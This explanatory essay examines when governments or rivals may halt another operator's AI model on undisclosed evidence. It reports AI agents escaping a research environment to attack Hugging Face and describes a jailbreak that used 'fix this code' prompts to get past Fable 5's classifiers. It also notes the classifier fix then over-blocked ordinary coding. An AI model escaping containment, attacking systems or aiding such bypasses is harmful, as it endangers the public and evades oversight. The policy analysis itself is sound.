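# Stopping Another Party's AI System on Evidence Its Operator Has Not Seen

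## What it means to stop a system on evidence its operator lacks

The company that builds an AI model usually knows the most about it. But sometimes an outsider, such as a government, regulator or competing developer, learns something the company doesn't know that suggests the model is dangerous. The outsider can tell the company and let it decide what to do. It can also ask the company to switch the model off, get a legal order forcing it to, or shut the model down without the company's help. Telling the company is rarely controversial, but the other options are, because they can take a working system away from its owner and users based on evidence the owner has had no chance to answer.

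In July 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This is a plaintiff's version of events, taken from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, part of a lawsuit that the state announced in November 2026 under the heading *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

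For a while, Hugging Face knew something important about OpenAI's models that OpenAI did not. Telling the company was the obvious course, since OpenAI could compare the report with its own records and had good reason to want such attacks to stop. The choice would have been harder if an intelligence agency had spotted the agents from inside a foreign network it had secretly broken into, or if OpenAI had replied that its tests were under control and continued them.

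The *operator* is the company or state that trains an AI model or makes it available to users. An *intervener* is an outsider that stops the operator's system or tries to. To *halt* a system is to make a training run or deployment stop, usually by ordering or persuading the operator to stop it. To *disable* a system is to make it unusable without the operator's cooperation, by cutting its supplies or interfering with it. A halt goes through the operator, who can object, check the claim or propose a smaller fix, while disabling denies the operator those opportunities. *Undisclosed evidence* is evidence that the intervener relies on and that the operator has not seen, or has seen only in part.

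An intervener can stop a system that was not dangerous enough to justify it (a *false alarm*) or leave running a system that someone should have stopped (a *missed danger*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may do harm if they act on incomplete information but may leave people exposed while they wait for conclusive evidence.

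### The reverse of ordinary regulation

In most regulated industries the company holds the information and the regulator asks for it. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives familiar examples: drug makers must let inspectors into their factories, tax authorities can demand financial records, and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial details.

In much of AI law, information passes from the company to the state. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, but even this request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

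*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with lawsuits, lists what developers have and their opponents usually lack: the model, the training data, internal documents about design decisions, usage logs, and the tools and computing power to analyse any of it. Developers also know what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests.

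When an agency has evidence that the operator hasn't seen, each side lacks information the other has. An agency with an alarming intelligence report about a model still doesn't have the logs or the training records, which might explain what the report describes. The operator might be able to settle the matter in an afternoon if it knew what to look for.

However, better access does not guarantee that the operator is right. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Even an honest, well-informed operator can be wrong about its own model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers cannot reliably say why their models produce particular outputs, and that tests before release do not reliably find dangerous capabilities.

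### What the evidence may be

*Classified intelligence* is the most obvious kind of evidence an operator may lack. Governments have information about hackers, terrorists and foreign states that private developers never see. An agency reading a criminal group's messages might discover that the group is using a particular model to break into power companies. Governments also produce secret evidence by testing models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs US agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The agencies are to share the results with developers "as appropriate", which gives them wide discretion over what to share.

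A *rival's research result* can be just as hard to obtain. A developer studying how its own model fails may discover that a technique that causes those failures also works on a competitor's model, since separately developed models sometimes share weaknesses.

Many worries about deployed models start with a confidential jailbreak report. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, such as hacking, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Several developers pay outsiders to report jailbreaks to them, and when that happens the operator is the first to learn of the flaw. The report becomes undisclosed evidence when the finder takes it to a government or another company instead. According to the operator's account, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026),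 a US government order took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June 2026 over a suspected jailbreak for which officials had offered only verbal evidence.

An *evaluator's restricted finding* comes from a body that tests models on someone else's behalf. An *independent evaluator* is separate from both the operator and the intervener. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Such a tester might tell an operator that its model did worryingly well on a weapons test but refuse to share the questions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would not count as independent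 if that department ordered the stop.

A *whistleblower's account* is an odd fit, because somebody inside the operator already has the information. An engineer might report that managers hid a bad test result. The company's leaders may not know about the result, or they may know about it but not realise that the regulator does too. Such reports are not always legally protected. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the legal research group LawAI points out that California's main whistleblower statute does not protect people who disclose serious public dangers that break no existing law.

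### Reasons for keeping it back

Interveners give several reasons for withholding evidence, and some apply far more to the public than to the operator. An intervener can often brief a few people at a company without publishing anything.

Fear of spreading a dangerous method is a strong reason not to post a working jailbreak on the internet, but it is usually a weak reason to withhold it from the operator, who already has the model and needs the method to fix it. The risk is greater if the operator has poor security, or if the same method may work on other companies' models that nobody has fixed yet. In those cases the intervener has reason to be careful about how they pass the method on, but reason to withhold it only if the risk is severe.

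Protecting sources is a better reason, but how good depends on where the source is. If the agency has an informant inside the operator, or is secretly reading the operator's traffic, telling the operator could expose the source. If the source is inside a foreign hacking group, the main danger is a leak, so briefing a few vetted staff may be enough. A whistleblower's name needs protecting from the operator above all, because the operator is the one who can retaliate. What the whistleblower reported may be safe to share, unless only one person could have known it.

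Officials can also rewrite secret material so that a company can use it. Anthropic says that staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year probing its Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave the company a list of warning signs of nuclear weapons work, written at a classification level that the company's team could receive. Anthropic turned the list into an automatic filter, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, and sent the results back for the agency to check. The filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in that test and flagged none of the harmless ones, though on real traffic it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. The process took more than a year between two willing parties, which is too slow for an agency that fears an attack tomorrow. Still, it suggests that officials can sometimes give a company usable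 information even when the underlying evidence is classified.

A whistleblower's evidence may reveal the operator's own trade secrets, which need protecting from competitors and the public but not from the operator. LawAI has proposed a designated government hotline or office for such reports, partly to protect those secrets. A rival's research result may instead reveal how the rival trains or tests its models, which is a good reason to keep the full file from the operator, its competitor. Withholding the file is harder to justify when the system is stopped, because the operator then loses its product without seeing all the evidence, and the secrecy protects a company that gains from the loss. Passing the result to an independent evaluator would avoid part of the problem.

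The remaining reason to withhold the evidence is distrust of the operator. An operator that learns what the intervener knows might delete logs, rush out a release, or train the model to pass a particular test without fixing the underlying danger. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares this with banks that game their stress tests. Distrust can be a good reason not to warn the operator in advance, but it is a much weaker reason to keep withholding the evidence once the system is off and someone has secured the records.

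### Routes to a stop

The mildest route is a *request*, in which the intervener asks the operator to pause and the operator can refuse. The operator may still be under pressure to agree. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission lists this among the enforcement powers it has had since August 2026, along with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission says its first tool of choice is technical talks with providers.

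Under a *legal order to the operator*, the operator cannot refuse without breaking the law. In the Fable 5 case, officials spent hours asking before they issued an order, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

When another party requests or orders a stop, the operator's own engineers carry it out, and they can take more limited measures than a full shutdown. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to emergencies, describes a range of options. An operator can block particular users, cap the number of prompts, filter certain outputs, remove the model's access to other software, or restrict access to a short list of approved customers, such as emergency services. The most drastic options are to pull the model from the market, cut the power or destroy the system. An operator that doesn't know what the danger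 is will struggle to choose among these, and may have to shut down everything when a filter would have been enough.

An intervener can also bypass the operator with an *order to its suppliers* of computing, electricity or network access. Most large models run in data centres, often on rented machines. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), companies that rent out computing power can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and can act on intelligence from law enforcement as well as their own observations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a milder measure, in which regulators cap how much computing a developer may use. When a supplier is ordered to cut off an operator, the supplier might see the evidence while the operator sees only that its machines have stopped.

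Sometimes *the supplier withdraws its service* under its own terms and conditions, without government involvement. This is quick, but it leaves a public decision to a business with its own interests. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amazon is both a major investor in Anthropic and a provider of its computing. Amazon also develops its own AI models.

The last route is *covert or physical interference*, such as hacking a training run or damaging a data centre. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) discusses a world in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. An operator whose system is stopped by covert or physical interference may never learn who did it or why.

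### Stopping training and stopping deployment

During a training run, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running it on huge amounts of data. Deployment means making the model available to users. Many models also go through a period between the two when only the developer's staff use them.

The public is usually more exposed to a deployed model than to one in training, which has no customers, and a developer can keep it off the internet. That isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, which came from experimental models that were supposed to stay in OpenAI's research environment.

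Outsiders also see much less before release. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can try to reproduce a claimed jailbreak. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators need facts about an internal system to establish jurisdiction over it, but cannot demand those facts until they have jurisdiction. A stop before release is therefore more likely to depend on a spy or a whistleblower.

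The losses from a pause also fall on different people. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if the trend since 2020 continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A pause does not waste that money, because developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can restart from the latest one. The operator still loses time, pays for idle machines and may fall behind its competitors. This assumes an orderly halt. Sabotage that corrupts the checkpoints could destroy months of work.

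Stopping a deployed model hurts its users immediately. Their applications may break, and *Deployment Corrections* warns that in certain industries this could lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. Stopping a popular model that companies have built into their daily work would be much more disruptive. The operator can easily switch a hosted model back on, but some customers may have moved to a competitor by then.

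None of this holds once the operator has published the model's weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who have already saved the model can keep running it and remove its safeguards, whatever the operator is ordered to do. An intervener worried about a release has to act before it happens, when few outsiders have tested the model and the evidence is hardest to check. If the intervener turns out to be wrong, the operator can still publish later.

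## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic had not published the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and customers used both models over the internet, so the company could switch them off in an evening. It did so on 12 June 2026, a few hours after the US Commerce Department told it to stop giving foreign nationals access. It restored Fable 5 for everyone on 1 July. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

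### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and better than all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets defenders find and patch vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards to keep ordinary users from getting the same ability.

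The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who found a way past the classifiers would then usually get answers only to requests within this margin, and so nothing very useful. Much of Anthropic's later defence rests on the claim that this is what happened with Amazon's researchers.

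A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times that the release was coming and that the officials had not objected. US and British government testers were among the teams that spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), though the company had said at launch that narrower ones would exist.

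Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the conflict to a Pentagon contract. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court.

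The two sides had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released in April. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identifies it as SK Telecom, which denies any such link. WIRED's sources say Anthropic ended the company's access as soon as the White House asked, and officials did not threaten export controls at that point.

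According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have given officials a reason to do what some of them already wanted. The finding could still be right, but it is harder to know how much it influenced the decision.

### What Amazon's researchers found

The fullest public description of the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security issues, but it wrote patches when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested whether the patches worked.

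A model has to find a vulnerability before it can patch it, so an attacker could make the same request about someone else's software and use the patches to find its weak points. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Moussouris does not think this was a bypass. Defenders need models to fix bugs, explain the fixes and write tests for them, which she considers the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. But the request looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic had tried to distinguish defenders from attackers by how they worded their requests, and Amazon's researchers had found wording that got through.

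Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all developers' frontier models. But an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model, an account Nolan repeats.

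Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It does not name them, and it is unclear whether they had tested Fable 5 themselves or were passing on what they had heard. Their calls would be much stronger evidence if each company had reported its own independent findings.

Amazon had several interests in the outcome. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan, and Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon also supplies computing to Anthropic, competes with it, sells access to its models through its cloud service, and belongs to Project Glasswing.

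Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor, which is some reason to believe that it was sincere, but it might have gained as a competitor. As a cloud company, it also had good reason to fear anything that helps hackers. In a statement, Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Its motives would matter a great deal if officials had to take its word for the finding, but they matter less because anyone with access to Fable 5 could try the technique.

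### Two accounts of the same Friday

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of calls with senior officials. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes the calls as tense. The officials included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a summary of the reporting by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Amodei argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, but the officials thought they had "proof" of a national security problem. Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

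David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused, Tom's Hardware reports. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable, and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He denied that the order was related to the Pentagon dispute. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

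A source on Anthropic's side gave Axios a different account, in which the government called at 1 pm and told the company to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. Anthropic's officials replied that the jailbreak was simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things.

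Nobody disputes that officials raised a jailbreak, that Amodei called it minor, or that Anthropic left the models running until the order came. The accounts differ most on how much warning Anthropic had. Officials say they spent hours that morning asking Anthropic to act, while Anthropic's source describes a sudden ultimatum. Both could be true if the morning calls were about a jailbreak and officials first called it a threat to national security at 1 pm. Herrera and Nolan's source complains only that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable 5 as a national security threat.

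"Fix it or withdraw it" also gave Anthropic less of a choice than it suggests, because Anthropic could hardly have fixed the problem in 90 minutes. It did eventually block the technique, but it had to train a new classifier, working with the government over about the next two weeks. It could have paused Fable 5 while it investigated, but according to both accounts it declined. If the finding was as minor as Anthropic believed, a pause would have cut off a great many customers for very little benefit. But Anthropic was asking officials to accept its judgement of its own product on a day when they had a report from one of its closest partners that seemed to contradict that judgement.

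### The letter and the shutdown

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. Its central demand was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

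The order's wording left American citizens free to use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm the company had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

The company put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. Al Carns, a British member of parliament quoted by Nolan, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Project Glasswing's members also lost Mythos 5, although they were using it to repair their own software.

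### What Anthropic had seen and what it had not

The letter contained almost no evidence. In it, Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology an adversary's military intelligence services might use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes a further reference to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". That phrase describes a category of technology without identifying what was wrong with these two models.

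Anthropic could examine the jailbreak even though the government had described it only verbally. On the evening of the order, the company said it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It had to respond without official confirmation that this was the right report. Anthropic was lucky that Amazon had already been in touch and that the technique was simple enough to reproduce. If the same tip had come from an informant, Anthropic might have had nothing to examine.

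Any evidence behind the suspicion of Chinese access remains hidden. On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) reported in Semafor, in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, citing one person familiar with the matter. He could not establish which organisation it was, how it had gained access, or how the White House knew. Anthropic told him that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

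Other outlets added to the story as they repeated it. Nolan wrote that Semafor had reported that the group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's Semafor article does not say that. He wrote about access to Mythos, while the jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable 5. It is also unclear whether the suspicion had anything to do with SK Telecom, since Albergotti did not name the group.

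Still, the suspicion is worth taking seriously, because the jailbreak does not explain the whole order. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and only vetted organisations could use it, so a trick for getting past Fable 5's safeguards was an odd reason to restrict Mythos 5. A fear that foreigners they did not trust had gained access to Mythos would explain why officials chose an export control and why they included Mythos 5. This is an inference from the order's form and scope, and other explanations fit too. For example, officials may have wanted to control the underlying model in all its forms.

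### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive American goods, software and technical information, usually through published rules. It can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter. The requirement covers a particular kind of transaction and takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

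The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. This makes sense for a chip design, because an engineer who has studied it can take the knowledge home, but it is less clear what knowledge a person would take home from chatting with Fable 5.

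Fable 5's users sent prompts and received replies, but they never received the model's weights, which would be the obvious thing to treat as an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software running on American servers. Rozenshtein points out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered remote access.

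Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes the objection further. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal anything. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original source code.

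The government's best reply probably concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, letting the rival use the model starts to look like handing over the technology. The Harvard essay counters that distillation resembles reverse-engineering object code. Both are possible but laborious, and BIS does not treat the possibility of reverse-engineering object code as a release.

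Rozenshtein offers the government another argument. Export rules cover information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build hacking tools. That could support restricting those answers, but the letter restricted the models as a whole. Commerce would therefore have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

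The order also applied to foreign nationals from every country, including close allies, whereas the rule that Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users from a particular set of countries, including China and Russia. Rozenshtein still thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

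Even if the order was lawful, an export control is a strange way to deal with a jailbreak, because it only restricts who may use a model, and anyone who still has access can exploit the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 with the flaw unfixed, while Anthropic's foreign engineers would have been barred from working on the model to fix it. The order took the models offline for everyone only because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

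### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Sacks had said the matter should be easy to resolve, but by Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in place. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build those, so that condition would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely.

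Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by Alex Stamos, a former Facebook chief security officer, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar code reviews, and that the order took a good tool away from defenders while China's models were improving.

Anthropic's use of Moussouris as an outside expert may have made things worse. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an official complained that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". She had held government advisory posts, and she says in a post about the order that she sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Whether or not the complaint was fair, the two sides had no tester they both trusted. Anthropic had picked Moussouris, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

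Talks went better when people other than Amodei led them. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Bloomberg's sources in Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick saying that Anthropic's engagement had "yielded significant progress", and adds that it was not clear how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

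The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because a short list of known organisations is easier to watch than the general public. The decision also let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again.

A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said that Commerce could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. "Circumstances" could cover almost anything, so Anthropic had little certainty that the restrictions would stay lifted.

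Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend them staff and computing power, and notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while talks continued over restoring Mythos 5 to the rest of Project Glasswing.

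### What the retesting found

Anthropic says it spent the two weeks before the controls ended reviewing Amazon's report and evidence with the government, Amazon and other partners. The published results come from Anthropic's own tests, which *Redeploying Fable 5* describes.

| Question | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Could weaker models find the same vulnerabilities? | Yes. Many could, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |
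| Could weaker models produce the one exploit demonstration? | Yes. All eight models named could, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Did the technique unlock abilities unique to Mythos? | No |
| How often does the new classifier block the technique? | In over 99% of cases |
| What does the new classifier cost? | It flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging |

If these results are right, the capabilities Amazon's report showed in Fable 5 were already available to attackers elsewhere, in one case from a freely downloadable Chinese model. That supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was narrow.

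The comparison with weaker models does not rule out the worrying possibility that the same wording might also get Fable 5 to find the difficult bugs that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic had earlier described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, and easy bugs are a poor way to tell a strong model from a weak one because both will find them. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability and gave access only to routine defensive work, and it may well be right.

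Officials also seem to have assessed the risk differently from Anthropic. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. By that reasoning, any gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming because of the model behind them, even if nothing dangerous has got past them yet. Anthropic based its assessment on what had got past them. Each side could be right by its own measure, and there was no published standard for deciding which measure to use.

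The new classifier is an awkward remedy on either view. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could spot the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker may still get help from a weaker model. The classifier makes more sense as a precaution against attackers finding harder bugs, which Opus 4.8 is less likely to find.

Moussouris had predicted that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the specific technique if Anthropic's 99% figure for blocked attacks holds, but some evidence supports the rest of her prediction. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restrictive on coding tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that some ordinary coding work would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to refine the classifier, but it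 did not publish a figure for the harmless requests that the classifier blocks.

The government's testers at CAISI examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the assessment is awkward for the Commerce Department, because it covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. It does not quite show that the order was a mistake, because safeguards can be very strong and still not strong enough for a model that hacks as well as Mythos 5.

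### An order that no court reviewed

The only lawsuit described in the coverage came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. No judge decided whether using a model over the internet is an export, or whether the government had enough evidence to act. Future disputes could easily end without a ruling too, because an operator that loses customers every day has good reason to negotiate, and successful negotiations leave little to sue about.

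Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through review by other departments. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters do not require their sign-off. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

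If CAISI did assess the models before 12 June, its assessment would be the best available evidence on whether the order was justified. It might show that officials had tested Amazon's claim or found something worse, or that they had relied on little more than Amazon's report. The published accounts do not describe its contents or establish whether CAISI finished it before Lutnick signed the letter. The suspicion about a China-linked group rests on one unnamed source, and there is no public evidence for or against it.

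It is hard to call the order a false alarm, even though the evidence made public so far points that way. The jailbreak appears minor in Anthropic's tests, and the government let the models return after a modest change to one classifier. But Anthropic could test only the evidence it had seen, so its retesting would not have covered any better reason that officials kept to themselves.

The case is also easy in some respects. Anthropic obeyed within hours, could restore the models whenever the government allowed it, and had already said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process. An operator that refused, or a state running its own model, would have raised other problems. In its share prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that the government could take similar action again, according to an October Reuters report in Business Standard,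 *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

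## The position that a public authority should stop first and be reviewed afterwards

The Fable 5 order convinced some politicians that the US government needs a law specifically for stopping AI models. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Lieu wants a senior official to be able to stop a dangerous model at once. The operator could challenge the order afterwards, but the model would stay off in the meantime.

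California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has backed a similar power for the state, and three other members of the House of Representatives are drafting another federal version. All of these are still proposals. European Union law already lets the European Commission have a model withdrawn, though the Commission must normally hear the company first.

### The case for not waiting

Wrongly stopping a hosted model is usually easier to undo than wrongly leaving it running. The operator can switch the model back on, but no one can reverse the deaths that result if hackers use it to cut a city's power. People who hold this position conclude that officials should need less certainty for a temporary stop than for a permanent ban.

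The more harm officials fear, the less sure they need to be before ordering a halt. Suppose a week's halt would cost the operator and its customers $50 million and would certainly prevent the harm. If the harm would cost $100 million, the halt is worthwhile only if the harm is more likely than not to happen that week. If the harm would cost $100 billion, a chance of just over 1 in 2,000 is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why people who worry about catastrophes will accept many false alarms.

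The same reasoning can justify almost any stop, because an official who imagines a bigger disaster needs less evidence that it will happen. Nobody can reliably measure a 1-in-2,000 chance of something unprecedented. A halt can also do harm that is hard to quantify, since hospitals were reportedly among the users who lost access to Fable 5. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the evidence that a particular danger is real and close.

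Supporters also distrust the operator's judgement. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An operator earns money every day its model runs, while others would suffer much of the damage from an attack. Even honest managers may find it easier to believe that a flaw is minor when fixing it would mean taking their best product offline.

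But officials have interests too. The public will blame them if they leave a model running and an attack follows, while the harm from an unnecessary stop falls mostly on the operator and its customers. Officials may also be in a dispute with the company, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic. The operator's bias is a good reason to let someone else decide, but officials may be biased too, so the later review has to be more than a formality.

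Speed is the best reason for stopping first and reviewing afterwards. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days. Lieu's bill would give officials up to five days to answer a company's request to reconsider an order, which is fast by government standards. If a five-day review had to come first, an attack like this one would be over before officials could act.

However, a fast legal power is only useful if officials learn of the problem quickly. They could hardly have ordered OpenAI to stop agents that nobody had yet traced to it. In that case, the power would mainly have helped prevent a repeat.

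Other dangers develop slowly enough for a hearing. If officials are worried about what a model will be able to do when its training ends in three months, they have time to hear from the operator. The case for skipping the hearing is strongest just before an operator publishes a model's weights, because no later order can recall them.

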